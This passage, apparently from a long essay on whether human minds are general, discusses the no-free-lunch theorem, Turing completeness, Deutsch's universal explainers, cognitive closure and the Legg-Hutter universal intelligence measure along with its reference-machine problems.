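| nuts | none | nuts | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| nuts | none | none | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none | nuts | nuts | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none | nuts | none | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none | none | nuts | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none | none | none | right | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the eight cases have equal weight, she is right half the time, and no other method would do better. Whatever she found in the first two pies, two possibilities remain, one with nuts in the third pie and one without. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. So every method is right in four of the eight cases, including always guessing "nuts" and always guessing the opposite of what she found in pie 2. The same reasoning works for a thousand pies.

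Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So all the methods have the same range of scores and the same average.

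The theorem has some strange consequences. Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have set aside and keeping whichever does best. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping whichever does worst would work equally well. Similarly, a program looking for the lowest point in a landscape would do no better by going downhill than by going uphill.

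In a 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that the no free lunch theorem shows "for a fact" that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers literally everything computable. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet for MIRI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

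Whether or not the theorem is trivial, it can't show that humans are specialists. When every problem counts equally, a human, a mouse, a tossed coin and a highly specialised program all get the same average score. If that is evidence against human breadth, it is equally strong evidence against any difference in breadth, including the difference between a person and a chess program.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from energy. A mind that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a mind that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds however much energy a learner has. The energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share, but one effort can serve many tasks. Beth studied the map of her new town once and could then drive anywhere in it, so how much a mind loses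 by being broad depends on how much its tasks have in common.

### Counting some problems for more

Both arguments treat every rule as equally important. LeCun's fraction is tiny because a rule for recognising faces counts the same as a rule that picks out a random half of all pictures. The no-free-lunch theorem likewise gives every possible problem the same weight.

The bakery shows what happens when the weights change. Suppose bakers tend to be consistent, so that "nuts in everything" and "nuts in nothing" have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six possibilities have 1/12 each. A customer who guesses that the third pie is like the second is now right with probability

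1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3

while one who guesses the opposite is right only a third of the time. No method can beat 2/3 with these weights, but many do worse.

Equal weights are a very strong assumption, even though they may sound like no assumption at all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that they amount to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next case is always fifty-fifty however many cases the learner has seen. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row. If all sequences are equally likely, a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads, so the learner should still give tails a 50% chance on the next flip.

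Yudkowsky compares this with Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of another head as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so after four heads and no tails it is 5/6. The rule doesn't favour heads or tails at the start, and it works for a coin with any fixed bias. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% works well only for coins with roughly that bias. A person is broader than either rule, since she can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would just settle on a probability of one third. Yudkowsky concludes that some learners really are more general than others in a world with patterns.

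Looking for patterns also does little harm if there are none. In a world of random coin tosses, every guess has an even chance of being right, so someone who sees imaginary patterns does as well as anyone else. She would do worse only in a world where patterns kept breaking.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that the problems people work on have patterns in common. They measure how simple data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print "heads" a million times, but a typical series of a million random coin tosses needs a program about as long as the series itself. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Weighting all problems equally therefore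 gives nearly all the weight to problems with no pattern to find, and so does LeCun's count of rules.

Real data is very different. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, arranged the numbers like pixels, and trained neural networks designed for images on them. The networks learnt to make good predictions even though the tables had no spatial layout. Language models also gave higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers, even before training, when their settings were random. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one flexible learner that favours simple answers can therefore deal with many unrelated subjects.

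This is good evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about the universe as a whole, because people mostly collect data when they hope to predict something from it. An airline keeps records of delays because it expects to find causes. People don't keep records of patterns they can't perceive, so a collection of real datasets can't show how common such patterns are.

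Chollet himself argued in 2019 that the theorem's "every possible problem" is a broader set than the problems that arise in our universe, which has particular laws. He added that people learn so quickly because of the assumptions they are born with. He still called human minds highly specialised, but on other grounds. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts the sceptics' point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the "target distribution", the range of problems it is learning to solve. This doesn't settle how wide that range is for humans.

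### Who gets to choose the weights

Wolpert agrees that real problems may not all be equally likely, and says his theorems "in no sense" recommend treating them as if they were. But he replies that unequal weights alone don't justify a particular method, because they can favour any method. Suppose the baker tends to switch after making two pies of the same kind, so that "nuts, nuts, none" and "none, none, nuts" have a weight of 1/4 each and the other possibilities have 1/12 each. The customer who guesses "same as pie 2" is then right only a third of the time, and guessing the opposite works twice as well.

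In Wolpert's view, people who try to refute the theorem by appealing to simplicity have assumed weights that favour simple problems. Experience cannot settle which weights are right, because two universes could match in every experiment done so far and differ in the next one. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying the belief that the future will resemble the past without already assuming that it will.

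In the 1990s Wolpert argued that a user who prefers one method must show that the real weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights need a justification too, and they think Wolpert had to provide it, since the claim that all methods are equivalent depends on equal weights. Wolpert also showed that each method does equally well if we average over every possible set of weights, but that average counts every set equally, which again needs a justification.

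We can compare the breadth of minds without solving Hume's problem of induction. Anyone who tests a child and a chimpanzee already assumes that the future will resemble the past, because otherwise today's results would be no evidence of what either could do tomorrow. Making the same assumption about the tasks isn't circular, because the assumption involves no reference to humans and doesn't favour them over chimpanzees.

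The world has patterns, which gives us a reason not to weight all problems equally, but it is much harder to decide which of the endless unequal weightings to use. Faces have patterns, and LeCun thinks the movements of gas molecules might too. Humans will look broad if faces get most of the weight and narrow if molecules do. Weighting problems by their simplicity is the best-known attempt to choose weights without considering what humans are good at.

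### No best learner

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe a weaker theorem that needs no weights. In the usual mathematical settings for learning, any fixed method for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another method does well. In the bakery, "same as pie 2" fails if the pies are nuts, nuts, none, and the opposite guess succeeds. So no learner can succeed in every situation where some learner could. This supports the sceptics better than the original theorem does, because it shows that some failures are due to the learner rather than the problem. But it doesn't show how many such failures there are or whether they matter.

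Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that this need not trouble people who use learning methods. Many standard methods need both data and a model, which is an assumption about what sort of pattern to look for, and the user can supply a different model for each problem. People also change their assumptions, for instance when a colleague suggests a better one, but the suggestion is then part of what they have learnt from. If everything a person has seen and heard counts as data, she has one way of getting from data to conclusions, and it will fail in some situations.

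Some results by the philosopher Gordon Belot, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, are more encouraging for anyone who wants to compare minds. They are about predicting endless sequences of ones and zeros. In several versions of this problem, for every method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in some other situations too. We can call the second method broader than the first without choosing any weights, even though no method is completely general. Humans and chimpanzees can't be ranked this way, since each can do some things that the other can't.

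### The hash example

Yudkowsky gives another example of a problem that no general mind could solve. A hash function turns a text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The hash is easy to calculate, but if the function is secure, the only practical way to recover the text from it is to guess. Suppose someone picks a random string of 4,096 ones and zeros, writes it on a slip of paper and publishes only its hash, which is equally long. Anyone who has the paper knows the string, but a vastly more intelligent mind without it would have to search through about 10^1,233 possible strings.

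Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. Even if checking a string took only one operation, that would be enough to check one in 10^1,113 of the possible strings. A quantum computer would need fewer steps to search them, but still more than 10^600.

Unlike most of the rules in LeCun's count, this problem can be solved by a program a few lines long. The program would try every string in turn until it found the right one, but this would take far too long. So a mind can fail at a task because there is no pattern to find, or because finding the answer takes more time than is available.

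Yudkowsky agrees that the example rules out perfect generality. But he thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude that minds differ only in how many problems they solve, and that it is therefore unremarkable that humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees. Even if no mind can learn everything, some can learn a far wider range of things than others.

LeCun does seem to reason this way when he concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized" because they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. If failing at nearly every function makes a mind specialised, then every possible mind is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program. The charge only partly applies to Goldfeder and colleagues, because they also rely on particular things humans do badly and accept that humans can learn a wide range of skills.

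Sceptics can fairly reply that their opponents' claims are large enough to justify mathematical scrutiny. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", which sounds like more than a comparison with chimpanzees. If he means that humans can learn most of what there is to learn, sceptics can reasonably ask how he would count it, and pointing out a fallacy in LeCun's argument doesn't answer that question.

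## Are human minds universal in principle?

Hassabis could reply that he doesn't need to count tasks. If humans can in principle learn everything that any mind could learn, they are general no matter which tasks we choose or how we weight them, and that standard isn't defined in terms of any species.

In December 2025 he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder quotes him as saying that a general system can learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are "approximate Turing Machines". LeCun replied that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, but would be terribly inefficient at most computations. He said efficiency is what matters when resources are limited.

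Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, conceded less in their written reply of February 2026. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete. They also deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, as adapting to any computable task. They think humans can do neither.

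LeCun's two positions are consistent, because his concession was about a person with unlimited paper. A brain alone has finite memory, as does a laptop, so neither is strictly Turing complete, and "approximate" is a fair word for both.

### A clerk with a rule book

Alan Turing based his imaginary machine of 1936 on a clerk doing sums. The clerk has a strip of paper divided into squares, looks at one square at a time, and follows fixed rules about what to write and where to look next. To add 1 to a number in binary, for example, she starts at the right-hand end. If the square contains a 1, she changes it to 0, moves one square left and repeats. If it contains a 0 or is blank, she writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and she can follow them without knowing she is adding.

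Turing showed that the clerk doesn't need new training for each new task. A single fixed set of rules tells her how to read and follow coded instructions on the strip, and those instructions can describe any calculation. With unlimited time and paper, she can then run any program that a computer can run. Some tasks, such as working out for every program whether it will ever stop, are impossible for her and for all computers.

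LeCun's point about efficiency becomes clearer with some numbers. Suppose one core of a laptop's processor does three billion simple operations a second, such as adding two 20-digit numbers. A careful clerk might take 30 seconds over each, including the time she needs to find the numbers and the next instruction. To do what the laptop does in one second, she would need

3,000,000,000 × 30 seconds = 90 billion seconds

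or 12,500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. To finish today, she would have had to start towards the end of the last ice age. At 30 operations to a sheet, her paper would make a stack ten kilometres high. If she made a slip once in every 10,000 operations, there would be 300,000 mistakes in it.

Hassabis did say "given enough time", so this doesn't refute him. But his claim is then about an imaginary person with unlimited time, patience and paper, and implies very little about what real people can learn.

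### How little it takes to be Turing complete

Very simple things are also Turing complete, including some that nobody would call generally intelligent. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that all update at the same time, in repeated steps. A square turns white if it and both its neighbours were the same colour, or if only the left-hand neighbour of the three was black. Otherwise it turns black. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and starts with the right pattern.

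In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, points out that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because manufacturers now find it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to build a special circuit. Pinker replies that the chip would be a poor choice for playing video games. Deutsch says that a universal computer mainly lacks knowledge. Someone can program it to speak any language, but it comes with almost nothing built in.

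Turing completeness probably doesn't separate humans from chimpanzees either. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge of how to learn language if surgeons could somehow put it there. If so, something other than a unique capacity for universal computation makes humans better learners.

Humans have the unusual advantage that a stranger can program them by talking. Most readers could follow the rules for adding 1 after hearing them once, whereas an engineer would have to set up a chip to follow them and, on Deutsch's view, a chimpanzee would need surgery. This is a large part of why humans can learn so much from one another. But following instructions is only one way of learning, and it requires somebody who already knows what to do.

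### Following a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to write replies that convince them he speaks it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some of his critics answer that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. But they agree that the man doesn't, and the dispute about human generality is over what he can understand.

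A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly argues that in kindergarten he could have learnt to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and couldn't have worked out a step he had forgotten.

Discovering a program is also harder than following one. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument which implies that no computer program can learn every computable pattern from data. Suppose a program tries to predict the next digit in a sequence of ones and zeros. Someone can write a second program that runs the first and always produces the digit it didn't predict. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program generates it, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If it were given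 the second program, it could run it and produce the whole sequence.

If brains work like Turing machines, the same argument applies to them. Hassabis may only have meant that, for each computable task, some arrangement of connections in a brain would perform it. That could well be roughly true, but it doesn't follow that a person could get from her present arrangement to that one by learning.

### Universal explainers

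In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks this requires both a Turing-complete brain and the right program, one that can guess at explanations, criticise them and make better guesses. A washing machine has a universal chip but lacks this program. The clerk's ignorance of what she is adding doesn't count against Deutsch's claim, because he doesn't think that following rules amounts to understanding.

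Deutsch's case begins with what explanations let people do. In the interview *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he observes that no other species has ever made a campfire, though many would have benefited from one. Evolution works by small changes, each of which must leave an animal that can survive. The bombardier beetle could evolve to squirt boiling water at its enemies because squirting cold water already helped a little and warm water helped more. Half a campfire is useless, so evolution can't reach a whole one in this way, but a person can imagine the finished fire and then build it. In a later interview, *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that being universal means "We can get to any idea".

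The campfire example shows that human thought can reach ideas that evolution can't, but not that it can reach every idea.

Deutsch also argues that no mind could understand more than humans can. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the limit is speed or memory, people can use paper, computers or, one day, implants. He told Harris that if aliens had a terabyte of knowledge and our brains held only 100 gigabytes, we could in principle enlarge our brains. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he considers whether aliens might have special brain hardware for concepts we lack. Any such hardware would only take in signals and send out others, he says, so an artificial device could do the same job for us. If no such device could overcome the limit, he thinks that part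 of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing in it would be "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". On this view, no mind can explain a great deal but still less than other minds can.

### Testing Deutsch's argument

The reply about special hardware relies on a principle that Nielsen states in *Interesting problems*: "Every physical process can be simulated by a universal computing device." If this is true, a person with enough paper could simulate an alien's brain having a brilliant idea. But like the man in Searle's room, she could fill her ten-kilometre stack without grasping the idea. So the principle alone doesn't show that she could understand what the alien understands.

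Implants might give her that understanding, but then we have to decide how much can be added to a mind before its abilities stop being human. Deutsch thinks that the right surgery could turn a chimpanzee into a person. Chimpanzees are therefore also universal explainers in principle, unless we rule out such changes and judge humans by the brains they already have. Deutsch could answer that humans can invent their own improvements, while chimpanzees depend on someone else to invent theirs. This difference is enormous, but it supports only the comparative claim.

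This problem arises even with ordinary computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always have different colours. They used a computer to check almost 2,000 arrangements. Mathematicians understand why checking them settles the question, so the computer may have done only the tedious part, as Deutsch would say. But some mathematicians complained that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough. If a mind had to hold all of a much longer explanation at once to understand it, a human couldn't get that understanding from a computer's report that every step was correct.

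The accusation of supernaturalism is the weakest part of the argument, and Deutsch's own view of chimpanzees shows why. He thinks their brains are probably big and fast enough for human thought but lack the right program. They can't write it themselves. So quantum theory is beyond them for a reason other than speed or memory, yet it isn't supernatural. Some other theory might be beyond humans in the same way.

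To rule that out, Deutsch has to show that minds cross only one threshold, and that humans have crossed it. Computers have such a threshold. Once a computer is universal, new kinds of instruction can make it faster but can't let it compute anything new. Mathematicians can prove this because they have an exact definition of computation, but nobody has a comparable definition of explanation. Deutsch concedes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that other levels of universality could conceivably exist below the universal explainer. He only "tentatively" assumes that there are none, because he knows of no plausible argument for them. He also told Naval that claims of this kind rest on argument, since nobody can prove anything about what they can't define.

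Patel suggests that cats may be a halfway case. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump at the handle, as if testing a guess about how the door worked. Deutsch replies that genes can supply a program sophisticated enough to deal with new situations, and that cats can't tell stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining. Patel worries that if creativity can be limited in cats, it could also be limited in humans, though less severely. Deutsch's reply gives a reason to doubt that cats are creative at all, but it doesn't show that creativity can't have limits.

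Patel also mentions a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is culture and motivation. He gives the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, and whose brain doesn't prevent it, but who will never want it enough to learn. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he gives a similar explanation of human prehistory, arguing that people went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress because their cultures trained children not to think of anything new.

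Both explanations may be partly right. But if culture or lack of interest can explain any failure, however widespread or long-lasting, then no human failure can count against the claim that humans are universal.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think there are truths that humans could never understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He compares people to a rat in a maze where the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. The rat can learn many mazes but never this one, because it can't form the idea of a prime number.

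The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, under which a mind is closed to a theory if its "concept-forming procedures" can't extend to an understanding of it. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, since every mind in our position would share it. McGinn's main example is how a brain produces consciousness. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that this method can't explain consciousness. He still believes that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, so in his view it is the kind of case Deutsch's argument leaves out, something natural and explicable that humans can't explain.

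Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that we should expect such limits because natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. It cites quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it works, though most of them can't make sense of it. Evolution does give us a reason to doubt that human minds are perfect. But humans can do algebra, which selection didn't design them for either, so their evolutionary origin doesn't show where their limits are.

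The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that rats and monkeys can't even understand the questions that are beyond them, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness. He also pointed out that, on Chomsky's own account, people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, which suggests they could understand the answer if it can be put into sentences. But a person can follow the grammar of every sentence in a physics textbook and still not understand the physics. A course might help her, but whether a course would always help is what's in dispute.

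Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003, arguing that it makes no sense to say we understand a problem well but couldn't understand what would count as a solution. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* defends McGinn against him. A four-year-old who asks why the sky is blue has no idea what sort of thing the answer will be. Kriegel could say that the child doesn't understand her question well, but perhaps adults don't understand their questions about consciousness well either.

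Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two ways of failing to understand. People may be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they may have a true theory that never feels as if it makes sense. McGinn writes of his head spinning and of how "numbingly difficult" the problem is, which is evidence only of the second. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. The feeling can also fade, as it did with the ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible creatures cause disease, which once seemed just as absurd.

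This is a good reply to McGinn, and Vlerick and Boudry add that they haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything. It supports Deutsch less, because he says that prediction is only a tiny part of what a scientific theory provides. If people had equations that always worked but couldn't say what was going on, by his standard they wouldn't yet have explained it.

### What evidence could bear on it

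An unsolved problem looks the same whether it is beyond human understanding, which Chomsky calls a mystery, or just very hard. In the nineteenth century, many scientists thought that living things needed a special force that chemistry could never explain, but biochemists later explained living processes without one. Cases like this are a reason not to judge a problem unsolvable too early. But they include only problems that people eventually solved, so they don't show that humans can solve every problem.

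Psychologists could look for closure using puzzles instead of the mysteries of philosophy. A computer could generate short rules at random, so the experimenters would know that each puzzle had an answer. Volunteers could then spend months trying to find each rule, or to understand it when a teacher explained it. If nobody could grasp some of the rules, even with paper and good teaching, and a theory of how people form concepts had predicted which ones, that would be real evidence of closure. If everyone eventually understood every rule, Deutsch's view would gain some support, at least for rules of that length.

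Another mind that knew more than humans would provide a better test. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professional Go players had made markedly better moves since programs overtook them, which suggests that people can learn from a player far stronger than any human. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' moves, so players would have to be tested on new positions and asked to explain their choices. To test whether humans could learn a scientific theory, the other mind would first have to prove that it understood the theory, by making predictions or building devices that no human could, and then try to teach it. If generations of able students failed to learn it, and a small change to the brain let them succeed, Rees would look right. Deutsch could still say that the teacher hadn't found a good enough explanation, but he would need a reason to think a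 better one existed.

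## Can generality be defined by averaging over all computable environments?

Even if some ideas are beyond every human, we could still measure how wide a range of tasks a mind can handle. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. It scores a mind by its average success over all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight.

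### How the measure works

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this definition exact, they treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. Nobody explains the task, so the agent has to find out what brings reward.

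In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each turn and the player guesses how many will land heads. If she is right, she keeps the coins. With fair coins she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, she should eventually notice and change her guess. The same scheme could describe a chess match or a day's work in a shop.

Legg and Hutter score an agent in each environment by its expected total reward. They allow only environments where this total can't exceed 1, so each score is between 0 and 1. To combine the scores from infinitely many environments, they have to give some environments more weight than others, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity.

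Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person gives the expected answer, 10. They do so even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations, and this weighting ensures that they do.

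They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which here is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

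This formula specifies the tasks, the weights and the standard of success. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that it doesn't limit how much the agent may compute. Legg and Hutter left out such a limit on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer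 could run it, partly because no program can compute K in every case.

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence doesn't refer to humans, their jobs or their senses, and they write that the measure is "in no way anthropocentric". But the length of a program depends on its language, which somebody has to choose.

### A choice that can reverse the ranking

The reference machine is the universal computer on which we measure program lengths. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that if this machine resembles the programming language Lisp, environments built from lists have short programs and so count for more, whereas a machine resembling Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules.

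A universal computer can run any program written for another if a translator is added, which adds only the translator's length to the program. So changing the reference machine can't change K by more than a fixed amount, however complex the environment is. Legg and Hutter call this "some protection", but admit that the ranking of agents can still change.

Suppose there are only three environments (a maze, a card game and a weather forecast) and two reference machines, X and Y. The programs are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple.

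| Environment | Agent A earns | Agent B earns | Length on X | Length on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Weather forecast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 2 bits |

On machine X the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the scores are

A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525

B: 0.3/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.4875

and A leads. On machine Y the weights are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, so the scores are

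A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.2625

B: 0.3/8 + 0.9/2 + 0.9/4 = 0.7125

and B leads by a wide margin. Most people would call B the broader agent, since it does well in two environments out of three, yet machine X ranks the maze specialist higher.

No program's length in the example changed by more than two bits, but real translators are much longer. A 100-bit translator could multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same problem in programs that learn to predict sequences. These programs' performance guarantees keep the same form on any reference machine, but the constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the translator's length.

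### What Hibbard, Leike and Hutter proved

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how to build a reference machine that favours any chosen environment, such as chess. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" simulates chess. Every other working program must begin with, say, eleven zeros, followed by a program for an ordinary computer. The machine can still simulate every computable environment, so it meets the formal requirements. But chess has half the weight and all other environments together have less than a thousandth, so Deep Blue would outscore nearly every human.

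Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further. They consider weightings that give every computable environment some weight above zero, and they treat the choice of such a weighting as the choice of a reference machine. They prove that, for any margin, however small:

- Any agent that a computer could run scores within that margin of the highest possible score on some reference machine.
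- If AIXI is using one reference machine, there is another on which it scores no more than the margin, while the best agents score within the margin of 1.
- If the reference machine for scoring stays fixed, there is a version of AIXI, using a different machine, that scores within the margin of the lowest possible score.

Even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum. Some reference machine assigns 99.9% of the weight to an environment that gives full reward while the agent does nothing and no reward from its first action onward. On that machine, a stone scores at least 0.999, while a person who presses a button on the first turn scores at most 0.001.

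Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes what its rival does. So if two agents don't tie everywhere, some reference machines rank one higher and some rank the other higher, which means some machine must rank mice above humans.

Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on this measure are entirely subjective. Their proofs show that such machines exist, but not that anyone would have a reason to use one.

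### Whether natural machines agree

Defenders of the measure can reply that the problem comes from deliberately contrived reference machines. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness tested a version of this idea on learning programs.

Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random numbers. They generated programs by picking symbols at random until they reached an end marker. Because this method produces short programs more often, they didn't have to calculate K. Each program served as an environment, with rewards from −100 to +100. They threw out programs that ran too long or ignored the agent's actions. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score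 zero on average.

The simplest learner, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored everything it observed. Three others used versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, roughly approximated AIXI. Legg and Veness usually tested each agent on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random choice up through Freq and the Q-learners to MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learnt slowly, but the other agents kept their order. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the positions of the observation and the reward.

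This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that natural machines give similar rankings. All the variations were small changes to BF, and Legg and Veness call their result "one data point". The agents were also easy to rank. One version of Q-learning includes a simpler version as a special case, and Legg and Veness tuned both, so the fuller version could hardly have done worse. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, such as one good with lists and one good with logical rules, on machines resembling Lisp and Prolog.

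A definition of a natural machine would help. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily universal machines can imitate one another. He hoped this would give each machine a stable long-run probability, but no such set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard computer. Leike and Hutter object that somebody would still have to choose the standard computer. The rule also might not exclude the machine that favours a stone, because its translators could be short. That machine divides the weight of ordinary environments by about a thousand, which adds only about ten bits to each program, and a rule that rewards doing nothing is short.

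*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from Leike and Hutter's result. If some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, it can't include machines that give arbitrary weights to environments. Natural machines would have to meet this requirement, but it doesn't identify them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could agree on a machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. They could still write programs in their favourite languages and translate them. Such an agreement would make scores comparable, just as agreeing to measure longitude from Greenwich made maps comparable. But the choice of machine would be a convention, like the choice of Greenwich, so it wouldn't show that humans are really broad.

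### The advantage of simple environments

Even with an agreed machine, a few simple environments could decide most of the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have complexity above 100 bits, because only finitely many programs are 100 bits or shorter and infinitely many are longer. Yet an agent's performance in the environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines its score.

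Suppose the rules of a board game take 1,000 bits to write. The game's weight in the average is then 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, so an agent that learns to play it perfectly adds almost nothing to its score. The same is true of any other single task with a description that long. Most things that make humans seem broad, such as law, cooking and conversation, probably need much longer descriptions.

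Alexander doesn't prove the figure of 100 bits, and the true cut-off depends on the reference machine. But Hibbard notes that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. This is true of any weighting of this kind, because the weights have a finite total. There are only finitely many programs of each length, so the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer, but the rate is a choice, and the weight doesn't have to halve with each extra bit.

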